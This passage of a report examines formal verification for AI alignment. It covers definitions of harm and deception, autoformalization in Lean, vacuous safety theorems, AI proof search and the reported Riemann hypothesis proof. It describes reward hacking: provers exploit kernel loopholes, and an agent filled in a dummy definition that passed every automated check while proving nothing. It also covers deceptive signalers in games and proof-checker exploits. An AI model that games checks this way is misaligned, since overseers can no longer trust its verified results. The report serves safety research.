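In a harder case, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take control. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than the crash would have. His utility is 0.5 for the fence, 0 for the crash and 1 for no injury, with a default utility of 1.

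The car harmed Bob by this definition. If it hadn't steered into the fence, and one holds fixed the fact that it didn't hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt. This seems unfair, because in reality he would have crashed. Beckers and colleagues therefore define strict harm, which has one more condition:

- **H3:** the outcome that would really have followed from the alternative is at least as good as the actual one.

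Doing nothing would have led to the crash, so the car didn't strictly harm Bob. But Bob claims that he could have swerved around the obstacle in time if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option and Bob's claim is true, the car did strictly harm him.

Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle this dispute. They think people can't discuss it properly until they spell out the causal structure, and that reasonable people can disagree about the default. That's a good defense of the definition as a tool for argument. It is less reassuring when "this car never strictly harms its driver" is the conclusion of a machine-checked proof, since the manufacturer could have made the theorem true by leaving the alert out of the model.

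Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that the basic definition is too permissive because it allows so much freedom in choosing what to hold fixed. Their definition compares an action with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction in the patient. Following the guidelines is the natural default action, so the doctor's action counts as harmless under that definition, though the doctor clearly harmed the patient by accident. The two definitions are much closer for strict harm.

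### Writing down the whole goal

Another approach is to define everything an AI should aim for. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* considers future AIs whose goals take the form of a utility function over states of the world. If someone could write down the right function, they might not need separate definitions of deception and harm.

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI tries to derive such a function from human brains. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. The AI first looks for a decision algorithm that has the same structure as a brain's causal processes and gives the shortest description of the brain's behavior. It then uses this algorithm to attribute beliefs and values to the person. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes how a social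 welfare function then combines everyone's idealized utility functions into one.

Ku has written the theory as a computer program, so it's more exact than most moral philosophy. But nobody has the inputs it needs, and the summary calls the details an initial prototype. A commenter on Ku's original post thought the theory was unworkable in practice but might be useful as an ideal, like AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect learning agent that no computer could run. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku responds to the worry that a programmed theory of ethics may be brittle by saying that one could check whether the theory matches what people mean by "ought". That check would depend on Ku's theory of meaning.

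In her learning-theoretic research, Vanessa Kosoy tries to define agents and goals in a way that makes it possible to prove learning guarantees about them. In her proposal PreDCA, the AI uses such definitions to work out who its user is and what the user's utility function is. PreDCA assumes a mathematical theory that picks out the right agent and the right values. Tamsin Leake thought it was hard to predict whether the mathematics would capture the intended part of the user's mind, and proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) as an alternative.

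QACI defines an AI's goal in terms of a person's answers instead of their mind. Suppose a researcher receives a question in a file, works on it for a while and saves an answer. The goal depends on what the researcher would have saved if the file had contained a different question, such as what the AI should do.

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson state the goal mathematically and believe they have filled in most of the critical details. The formula has to find the question in a model of the whole world, replace it, and find the new answer. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* does this with functions that split a world into a piece of data and everything else. In most worlds these functions would return garbage, and the hope is that the correct matches outweigh the noise.

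In a discussion of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, Orthogonal, Leake's research organization, argues that data with a causal link to a person is an easier target than physical objects. A definition of "diamond" would have to remain correct however the AI comes to understand physics. The drawback is that the person who answers the questions gets all the power. QACI also assumes an AI that will pursue whatever formal goal it receives. People could write the formula in a proof assistant without being able to calculate its value for any real action.

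### Are definitions the bottleneck?

These difficulties suggest an argument that alignment lacks definitions more than it lacks proofs:

1. A proof assistant can establish a claim only if every term in it has a mathematical definition.
2. The most important alignment claims use terms such as "deceive", "intend" and "harm".
3. No available definition of these terms matches what people mean by them well enough.
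4. Better theorem proving doesn't produce better definitions.
5. Therefore, better theorem proving won't establish the most important alignment claims.

The first premise describes how proof assistants work, but the second is open to challenge, because a stricter property that is easier to define may be enough. For example, an AI that can't influence people at all can't deceive them. Sahbane and colleagues tried this by removing the signaler's influence on the target during training. In the bluffing game, the signaler became honest. In a second game, where it could earn points only by influencing the target's choice, honestly or not, it learned nothing. Safety claims about physical systems with narrow tasks may avoid the difficult terms while losing less capability.

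The examples in this section partly support the third premise. The definitions give sensible answers in many cases, and they often fail where people disagree anyway, as with Bob and the car manufacturer. A regulator could set the default and the list of options, much as tax law defines what counts as income. Deception by a language model is harder to handle, because it's unclear how to measure the beliefs the definition refers to.

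The fourth premise is the weakest, because people often discover that a definition is wrong by trying to prove something with it. Soares and colleagues learned from failed designs what a corrigible agent would need, and the definition of intention improved after other researchers worked out its consequences. Beckers suggested the example of the student who doesn't intend to get a job, which led Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner to look more closely at how they separated means from ends.

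Proof assistants could speed this up. The causal models in this section have finitely many variables and values, so writing the definitions of intention and harm in Lean should be fairly routine, and Lean could then confirm the verdict in each example. Sahbane and colleagues already have an ordinary program that checks for deception by trying every possible setting of a game. It never gives a wrong answer on their two small games, but they expect it to become impractical for larger ones. An AI system could also search for the smallest models in which two definitions of harm disagree, though people would still have to decide which verdict is right.

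## Translating informal claims into formal statements

Once people have settled what a claim means, someone has to write it in the language of a proof assistant. AI systems now do much of this translation, which researchers call autoformalization. It covers both the statement of a theorem and its proof, but a proof assistant can catch mistakes only in the proof.

### Statements and proofs

The kernel can check a translated proof because there is a formal statement to check it against. If an AI misreads a step of the original argument, either the Lean proof fails or it proves the theorem in a different way. The second outcome matters only if the goal is to find out whether the original argument works.

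Lean's kernel checks the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the English claim. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a 2026 university course, uses the claim that every prime above 2 is odd as an example. It shows that Lean also accepts a theorem about every prime p that equals 4, which is vacuous because 4 isn't prime.

As in the learning-theory project AI4SLT, people usually notice a mistranslation that makes a statement false when they can't finish the proof, but they can miss one that leaves the statement true.

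### A translation step by step

Some of the researchers behind AI4SLT went on to build a system that translates whole research papers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe how several AI agents, all running GPT-5.5, divide up the work. People supply the paper and a file that states the target theorems. A translation of this kind has six steps:

1. Retrieve definitions. The system finds out which of the paper's concepts Mathlib already has. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, describe a program called Aria that breaks a statement into its concepts and builds up from the ones it finds in Mathlib.
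2. Draft the statements. In LeanMarathon, one agent writes a "blueprint", a Lean file with every definition, lemma and theorem the proof will need. Each lemma and theorem has its ordinary wording beside it and `sorry` in place of a proof.
3. Compile. Lean confirms that every symbol has a definition and that the types fit together. A script also checks that the dependencies in the prose match those in the code.
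4. Repair. If the file fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again. A separate agent fixes deeper faults, and it has to decide whether each one comes from the translation or from the paper.
5. Test for faithfulness. A reviewing agent, which can't edit anything, compares the target theorem with the blueprint's prose and its Lean code. Work on the proofs starts only when it finds no mismatch.
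6. Prove. Each remaining agent takes one lemma. It first looks for faults in the statement and tries to find a counterexample. It can't change the statement while proving it, so it can't make its job easier by weakening the lemma.

LeanMarathon proved all seven target theorems from two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. This took 258 lemmas and theorems and about $1,070 of computing at GPT-5.5's prices. Aristotle, a commercial agent, finished neither paper.

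The agents caught several statements that compiled but were too weak. One theorem bounded an infinite sum from above. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum of real numbers that doesn't converge, so the theorem would have held even for a sum that grows without bound. The agents added the condition that the sum converges. Another statement was meant to constrain a random process, but a process that never moves satisfied it. In the largest run, the repair agent traced 26 faulty parts of the blueprint to the translation and only 6 to the paper.

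The same model drafts and reviews the statements, so its review may miss errors it made in drafting. The automated checks also missed a fake definition. Zhang and colleagues used the system to formalize OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, which depends on number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The system represented a number field by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed every automated check, but it proved nothing about number fields. The run stalled later, when the geometry needed properties that the dummy record didn't have.

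A very long proof can have a simple statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents proved the theorem in Lean in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. But as Miranda pointed out, a person only has to check the statement, which uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. If Claude misdefined an advanced concept, the mistake can't change what the final theorem means, because its statement doesn't use that concept.

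### Measuring faithfulness

One way to score a translation is to compare it with a human-written reference statement. Requiring the two to match symbol for symbol is too strict, since there are many ways to write the same thing. Requiring a Lean proof that each implies the other is too loose, because any two proven theorems imply each other, so 1 + 1 = 2 would count as equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem.

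BEq+ checks whether two statements are equivalent, allowing only routine steps in the proof. According to Min and colleagues, it is right 98.0% of the time when it accepts a pair, but it accepts only 48.3% of the pairs that are equivalent. A stricter test that only unfolds definitions makes no false matches but accepts only 30.9% of equivalent pairs. BEq+ can still wrongly accept a pair when both statements are very easy to prove. For example, it can accept n × 1 = n as a translation of n + 0 = n.

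The reference statements are often wrong too. Researchers corrected 118 of the 371 problems in ProofNet, a widely used benchmark, and at least 58 errors have been found among the 672 problems in another benchmark, PutnamBench. A new safety claim has no reference statement, so this method can show how good a translator usually is but not whether it translated that claim correctly.

Models translate unfamiliar material less accurately. Min and colleagues report a best score of 71.4% on theorem statements in Euclidean geometry, after people had formalized all the definitions. On another geometry benchmark that doesn't use Mathlib, a model trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean scored 0%, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 20.6%.

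Translating the Lean statement back into prose doesn't require a reference. One language model writes the prose, and another compares it with the original claim. Min and colleagues warn that this method gives no guarantee, and they don't report how often it gets the right answer. It would probably miss the mistake about the infinite sum. That mistake comes from how Lean defines a sum, so the faulty Lean statement translates back into almost exactly the sentence in the paper.

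The remaining option is expert review, which is the standard for judging the automated methods. It is slow, and people make mistakes, as they did when writing the faulty statements in ProofNet. Experts can also disagree about what counts as the same statement. Min and colleagues give the example of the claim that a certain integral is greater than 0. The integral equals ¼, so someone who sees this at a glance might accept "¼ > 0" as a translation, but most people would say it leaves out the point of the original claim.

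### One safety claim, three theorems

Consider the claim "the agent causes a catastrophe with probability at most ε". Suppose the agent runs a chemical plant and ε is 1 in 1,000 per day. Each day is normal, has a sensor fault or brings an attack by saboteurs, and the agent either runs the plant or stops it. Here is a model of this in Lean:

```lean
inductive Day where
  | normal | fault | attack

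inductive Act where
  | run | stop

def perThousand : Day → Nat
  | .normal => 990
  | .fault  => 9
  | .attack => 1

def catastrophe : Day → Act → Bool
  | .attack, _    => true
  | .fault,  .run => true
  | _,       _    => false

def harm (plan : Day → Act) (d : Day) : Nat :=
  if catastrophe d (plan d) then perThousand d else 0

def risk (plan : Day → Act) : Nat :=
  harm plan .normal + harm plan .fault + harm plan .attack

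def agent : Day → Act
  | .normal => .run
  | _       => .stop
```

An attack ends in catastrophe whatever the agent does, and a sensor fault does so only if the agent keeps the plant running. `risk` is the number of days per thousand that end in catastrophe. All three of the following theorems appear to express the safety claim:

```lean
theorem within_limit : risk agent ≤ 1 := by decide

theorem careful_plans (plan : Day → Act)
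    (careful : ∀ d, catastrophe d (plan d) = false) :
    risk plan ≤ 1 := by simp [risk, harm, careful]

structure SafeAgent where
  plan : Day → Act
  safe : risk plan ≤ 1

theorem safe_agents (a : SafeAgent) : risk a.plan ≤ 1 := a.safe
```

`within_limit` is faithful to the model. The agent stops the plant when a sensor fails, so only attacks end in catastrophe, and they happen on one day in a thousand. Two small lemmas can support this reading. One confirms that the three frequencies add up to 1,000. The other confirms that an agent that always runs the plant has a risk of 10, so the limit of 1 excludes at least one agent. Neither lemma can show that real saboteurs attack this rarely.

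`careful_plans` looks more impressive, because it covers every agent that never acts in a way that leads to catastrophe. But it is vacuous. No agent in this model meets the condition, since both actions lead to catastrophe during an attack. The proof looks perfectly normal and never mentions the contradiction. To expose the problem, one can try to prove that at least one plan is careful:

```lean
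example : ∃ plan : Day → Act, ∀ d, catastrophe d (plan d) = false
```

This attempt will fail, and Lean can prove the opposite.

`safe_agents` assumes its conclusion. The theorem mentions only a `SafeAgent`, but the definition of `SafeAgent` requires a proof that the agent's risk is at most 1. (The definition of an aligned AI in the Lean paper on utility theory includes a safety condition in the same way.) Trying to apply the theorem to a particular agent reveals the problem, because turning `agent` into a `SafeAgent` requires proving that its risk is at most 1, which is what the theorem was supposed to show. Checking whether any `SafeAgent` exists would not reveal the problem, because at least one does.

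The `#print axioms` command doesn't reveal either fault because it doesn't report a theorem's assumptions. *Lecture 6* describes a real project with two theorems that depend on a condition nobody has shown can hold. The project labels them as conditional, which is good practice, but Lean doesn't require it.

### What people still have to read

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formalization that passes the checker but doesn't mean what its author intended. It lists five common causes: a definition that doesn't match the original concept, a missing or extra assumption, a different conclusion, a misplaced "for all" or "there exists", and Lean's default types. As an example of the last, an AI might try to formalize 3/2 = 1.5 without specifying what kind of number it means. Lean then assumes natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and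 the AI can end up with a proof that 3/2 = 1.

Their tool works out which parts of a project a person has to read to understand a given theorem. It starts with the definitions in the theorem's statement, then adds the definitions those depend on, and so on. It leaves out anything that appears only in proofs, because the kernel has already checked those. If everything on the resulting list and everything the project uses from Mathlib means what it should, then so does the theorem.

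For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, the tool cut the list from 227 items to 14. For Carleson's theorem, a difficult result about Fourier series, it cut 1,963 items to 5. The average reduction was 99% in a project on the prime number theorem but only 27.3% in one on digital signatures, where the theorems depend mostly on new definitions.

Alignment theorems will probably look more like the digital signatures. For `within_limit`, the tool would remove nothing, because the theorem depends only on definitions, all of which affect its meaning. Yanahama and Sannai also counted items and didn't measure how long people take to review them, and one subtle definition can take longer to check than fifty simple ones.

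### Translating whole theories

Most research on autoformalization has concerned single statements whose definitions are already in a library. Min and colleagues argue that AI should learn to translate whole theories: the basic concepts, the definitions built on them, the supporting lemmas and the final theorems. Formalizing the Kepler conjecture, a single statement about the densest way to stack spheres, took 11 years because people had to build so much of the surrounding theory. Min and colleagues wrote that no existing method attempted the lower layers of a theory, such as its basic concepts.

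That was soon out of date, because in November 2026 a startup called Axiom Math released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, an online algebraic geometry reference of about 7,500 pages. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that the Lean version has about 16 million lines, making it about seven times the size of Mathlib, which it builds on. Groups of AI agents translated thousands of theorems in parallel. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Axiom gave the agents only a loose hierarchy and that they found many of their tasks themselves.

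The Stacks Project is among the easiest works of advanced mathematics to translate. Its editors require every theorem to have a proof and every assumption to be stated explicitly. Each result has a permanent four-character tag, and each step of a proof cites the results it relies on by tag. The text therefore already contained much of the plan that LeanMarathon's agents had to produce.

Axiom Math divides the library into two parts. `StacksCore` holds code that a person has compared with the original text, and `StacksFrontier` holds code written by AI agents that nobody has compared with it. Lean has checked every proof in both. The distinction matters more here than for Fermat's Last Theorem, because other people will use these definitions in their own statements. If a definition is wrong, every later theorem that uses it may mean something other than its author thinks.

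Some of Lean's leading developers worry about this kind of speed. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) reviews an essay that seven of them published in October. The seven support formalizing all of mathematics with AI but think a poor formalization is worse than none. They would rather throw out deficient AI code and redo it with AI's help than clean it up.

Axiom's later work shows why people still need to read what AI systems write. The company published about 1.33 million lines of Lean on an extension of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof takes three published theorems as axioms. Specialists still have to check that the Lean versions match the original papers, according to Inc. Russia.

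### Why alignment is harder to translate

Mathlib defines probability measures and vector spaces, but not agents, oversight or deception. De Moura estimates that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover all of modern research mathematics. Nobody could list the missing definitions for alignment, because researchers don't agree on which concepts to include. An AI that translates an alignment paper therefore has to invent most of the definitions, and LeanMarathon produced a dummy record in the same situation.

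Even a simple word like "causes" can have more than one reasonable translation. `within_limit` counts every catastrophe that happens while the agent is in charge. But the claim was about catastrophes that the agent causes, and an attack would end in catastrophe even if the agent had acted differently. If "causes" means that another action would have prevented the catastrophe, the agent's risk is 0, not 1. Both versions compile, so the people who rely on the theorem have to choose the meaning.

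Alignment claims also leave out more than mathematical ones do. In one of the Erdős papers, the phrase "an induction gives" turned into 22 items in Lean, but experts agree on how to fill that kind of gap. In an alignment claim, "at most ε" doesn't specify a period of time, and the choice of period changes the claim. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per day adds up to about 31% over a year if the days are independent. The claim also doesn't specify where the probabilities come from or whether they still hold after saboteurs learn how the agent behaves.

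Legal rules are an intermediate case. Min and colleagues describe three clauses of HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, that cover patients, their representatives and minors. Each clause affects the others, so one has to translate them together. Researchers have translated fragments of HIPAA into Cedar, Amazon's authorization language, but nobody has translated a large body of such rules in full. Lawyers at least have an official text, and courts to settle what it means.

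The Annals Challenge, which Alonso describes, could be a useful model. Its goal is to state the theorems from a leading mathematics journal in Lean without proving them. A similar collection of alignment claims would let researchers argue about the definitions, and find the vacuous ones, before anyone spends money on proofs.

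## How AI systems find proofs and how far they have got

Once a claim has a formal statement, AI systems search for a proof by trial and error. A model proposes a step or a whole proof, and the kernel accepts or rejects it. Kang and Kim point out that a better model only changes the order in which candidates arrive, so it finds proofs sooner. If the search ends without a proof, the statement may be false, impossible to prove from the axioms, or just hard to prove.

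### Searching for a proof

The theorem that one deny is enough to refuse access is a convenient example. Lean displays a goal, which is whatever remains to be proved, and the model responds with a tactic:

1. The model tries `rfl`, which asks Lean to compute both sides of the equation and compare them. This fails, because Lean can't run `authorize` without knowing what `front` contains.
2. The model tries induction on `front`. Lean replaces the goal with two smaller ones, in which `front` is empty or begins with some decision `x`.
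3. `rfl` now proves the first goal but fails on the second, because `x` could be allow or deny.
4. The model splits the second goal into those two cases, and the tactic `simp` finishes both.

A tree search keeps several partial proofs open, tries a few tactics on each, and goes back when a line of attempts leads nowhere. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces the use of language models for this to OpenAI's GPT-f, which worked in Metamath. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof added a second network that estimates how promising a partial proof is. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

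Developers can also train the model on accepted proofs. In expert iteration, the model tries to prove a large set of statements, its successful proofs join the training data, and the next version tries the statements that remain unproved. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the kernel accepts the proof, and is typically 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. Because people don't have to grade the proofs, this training doesn't favor errors that human judges miss, one of Bowkis and colleagues' worries about automated alignment research.

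Reinforcement learning favors errors that the kernel misses. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes in his talk, warns that it is "just so good at finding these backdoors". The reward also doesn't depend on whether the statement is faithful, so a model gets the same credit for proving a vacuous theorem as for proving a useful one.

### Agents that read error messages

Many recent systems are general-purpose coding agents that can run Lean, rather than models trained only to prove theorems. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal verification company Galois, describes an early attempt in 2025. A Galois researcher asked Claude Code to formalize a 2009 paper on concurrent programs that the researcher had co-written.

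The agent first wrote a plan, then broke the large theorems into lemmas and stated each one with `sorry` in place of a proof. This lets Lean check that the lemmas imply the main theorem before anyone has proved them. To prove a lemma, the agent wrote a first version, ran Lean, read the error messages, guessed what was wrong and tried again. The researcher thinks this loop is why the agent did so well. Lean's strictness gives an agent detailed feedback, though people find it tiresome.

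Sometimes the fault was in a definition. In one case, the theorem was that an operation was associative, meaning that the grouping of its inputs didn't matter, but this was false for the data type the project had used. The agent had to replace the type and rewrite the definitions and proofs that depended on it. It succeeded on the second attempt, under close supervision.

The agent also got stuck repeating much the same fix. Its most damaging mistakes were misunderstandings that caused no error, which it wrote into code comments and later relied on. The project was about half finished at 2,535 lines, and the researcher thought it had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. By 2026, agents such as those in LeanMarathon were formalizing whole research papers from a list of target theorems.

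### Proofs about programs

In vericoding, a person supplies a specification, and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. In May 2026, Yao tested current models on 423 Lean specifications from an existing vericoding benchmark. With the benchmark's original procedure and no extended reasoning, the leading American models did about as well as their predecessors. An agent loop that let the model search Mathlib and keep revising its work produced the large improvement. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks within 50 calls to the model.

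Yao also combined agents with tree search. The better of two designs branched on everything an agent had read and tried, not only on its partial proof. It solved more tasks of medium difficulty and used less text, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest tasks.

A score of 95% shows that models can usually meet a specification someone has already written, but not that the specifications describe the right behavior. Yao thinks the field now needs harder benchmarks based on modern code.

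The conversion of zlib to Lean involved a much larger program. The main theorem in de Moura's slides is roughly `decompress (compress data level) = ok data`. For every compression level and any input smaller than 1 GiB, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. This property is important, and testing could not establish it. The theorem is still weaker than "correct for every possible input" suggests. It doesn't guarantee that the output is any smaller, since it would also hold for a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged. It also doesn't cover decompressing corrupted or malicious files, where one would expect many security problems. It applies to the new Lean version, not to the C library that most software uses.

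A simple program can serve as a specification. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, then asked an AI for an optimized version with a proof that the two always give the same result. The AI produced 70 lines without supervision, but a reader only has to understand the original three. In another experiment, ten agents spent a weekend building a small programming language with 52 theorems about it, and de Moura wrote none of the code. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that Google DeepMind has since used agents to verify the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal.

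This approach suits alignment only where someone can write the simple version. Nobody can write even a very slow program that recognizes deception.

### OpenAI's October catalogue

In October 2026, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 mathematical problems. The press reported 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and by 9 October OpenAI's own count was 719. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

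A paper with "some Lean code" may not be fully verified, because the code might prove only part of the paper or a different statement. The blog post argues that people should test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's papers by mid-November. OpenAI's catalogue of formalizations lists its review status as "unchecked", and OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could have problems.

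One entry was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that, apart from the negative even integers, every zero of the zeta function (an input at which it equals 0) has a real part of exactly ½. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above ⅞. A month later, a proof of the full hypothesis implied that this result was true, but the model's argument for it could still be wrong.

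### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalization to a wider family of functions. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional written version. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and that Tao had suggested a month earlier that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

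The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof of the original hypothesis. Their joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), goes through the four tests from the blog post:

1. **Is the statement right?** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
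3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in the others. The checkers also worked from the exported file, so malicious code hidden in the source couldn't affect them.

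Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds a check on the definitions. He compared all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof with the official copies, byte for byte, and found no differences. This check would have caught a secretly altered definition of the zeta function. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent kernel accepted the 1.5 million declarations they rely on.

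On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. The theorem statements were identical to the originals. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the compact edition, and all accepted it.

No serious dispute had appeared by early December. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions minor complaints about terminology and technical details but no documented error that would undermine the proof. Alpöge had written that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which newspapers repeated, but he said three days later that this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its president told the BBC that the rules dated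 from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

### What better provers change for alignment

If an alignment claim is stated precisely and follows from its assumptions, the difficulty of finding a machine-checkable proof is now a much weaker reason for not having one. The later theorems about debate and the argument that two FairBots cooperate are good candidates for such proofs. LeanMarathon has already proved research-level theorems, and there is no sign that the debate and FairBot results would be much harder.

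The Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal case, though. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before anyone could prove it, and it was already in Mathlib. Most alignment claims have no agreed formal statement. Others may have a precise statement that is false, such as "no input makes this network give a dangerous answer". A prover can help with a claim like that only by finding an input that disproves it.

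A stronger prover also makes a bad statement more dangerous. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the easiest proof may use the contradiction, and a model rewarded only for proofs the kernel accepts gets no reward for reporting it. To guard against this, people can use the same prover to check whether the assumptions can all hold at once. This check revealed that the theorem about the chemical plant was vacuous.

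Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, capabilities research may speed up more than the parts of alignment research that nobody knows how to test. One proof is limited evidence, because mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, while many AI experiments are slow and expensive. But the worry fits the distinction that Bowkis and colleagues draw between crisp and fuzzy tasks.

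### Proofs that nobody understands

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge himself admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

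This matters more to someone who wants to apply the theorem than to someone who only wants to know whether it is true. Real systems often meet a theorem's assumptions only approximately, and then the theorem doesn't strictly apply. A person who understands the proof can often tell whether a weaker conclusion still holds. For example, the proof of the debate theorem shows that stability is necessary because small lies add up over many steps. A developer who knows this can see which procedures are risky, which they couldn't learn from the kernel's approval alone.

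Following a proof can also expose a bad definition. The vacuous theorem `careful_plans` states that the plant's risk is at most 1 in 1,000, but its proof shows that the risk is 0. A risk of 0 should make a reader suspicious, because an attack in that model always ends in catastrophe. Nobody would notice this in a proof of 17 million lines.

People may still come to understand a proof after a machine has checked it. A checked proof is a good starting point for simplification, because a machine can confirm that each shorter version proves the same theorem. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the central idea of the Riemann proof. However, a full explanation takes more than shorter code. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long in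 its November version and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Two longer guides, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and nobody had fully reviewed them by the start of December.

The kernel can't check these guides, because they are in ordinary prose. Anyone who learns the proof from an AI's explanation has to trust the AI again, at least until they can compare the explanation with the Lean code. The Riemann hypothesis drew expert volunteers from around the world within a day, but a safety theorem that AI systems produce during a rushed research program would probably have far fewer readers.

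## When a passed check can be wrong

Several checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but an invalid proof can sometimes pass more than one checker. In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture. The formal statement had the intended meaning, so the problem wasn't in the translation.

### The trusted base

A passed check shows that a theorem holds only if everything in the trusted base is correct. For Lean, the trusted base has five main parts:

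- The kernel's code might skip a check that Lean's logic requires.
- An added axiom might be false or contradict the others.
- Notation and metaprogramming might disguise what a theorem means. Lean lets authors define new symbols and write programs that run while Lean compiles a file. An author could redefine ≤ so that `risk agent ≤ 1` looks normal but means something trivial. A program could also tamper with Lean's record of proved theorems, or take over the reader's computer.
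- The compiler matters if a proof relies on the output of compiled code. The kernel also depends on other software, such as a library for arithmetic with large numbers.
- The hardware might make a random error, such as flipping a bit in memory. Repeating the check on other machines would almost certainly expose this.

The kernel normally does the calculations in a proof by following the definitions step by step. This can be slow, so Lean also offers native evaluation, which compiles the definitions, runs the resulting program and adds its answer as an axiom.

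*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an invalid proof that Lean's editor marked as checked. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its definition on extreme inputs. The definition gave an empty piece of text where the compiled code returned a non-empty one. This contradiction was enough for a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was not in the kernel, and `#print axioms` listed the axiom that native evaluation had added. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days.

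### Why one proof of "false" is enough

Lean has a proposition called `False`, which it defines as a type with no members. Anyone who has a proof of `False` can prove any statement Q:

```lean
theorem anything (Q : Prop) (h : False) : Q := by
  cases h
```

The tactic `cases` splits an assumption into the ways it could be true and requires a proof of the goal Q in each. There is no way for `False` to be true, so there are no cases to prove. This rule is sound because nobody should ever have a proof of `False`. Any contradiction, such as the same text being both empty and not empty, proves `False` and therefore every other statement.

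A bug that lets through one proof of `False` could therefore let someone prove that the chemical plant's risk is 0 and also that it is 1,000. But proofs that don't use the bug are still valid, and people doing ordinary work are very unlikely to accidentally trigger the bugs described below.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture has been open for nearly a century.

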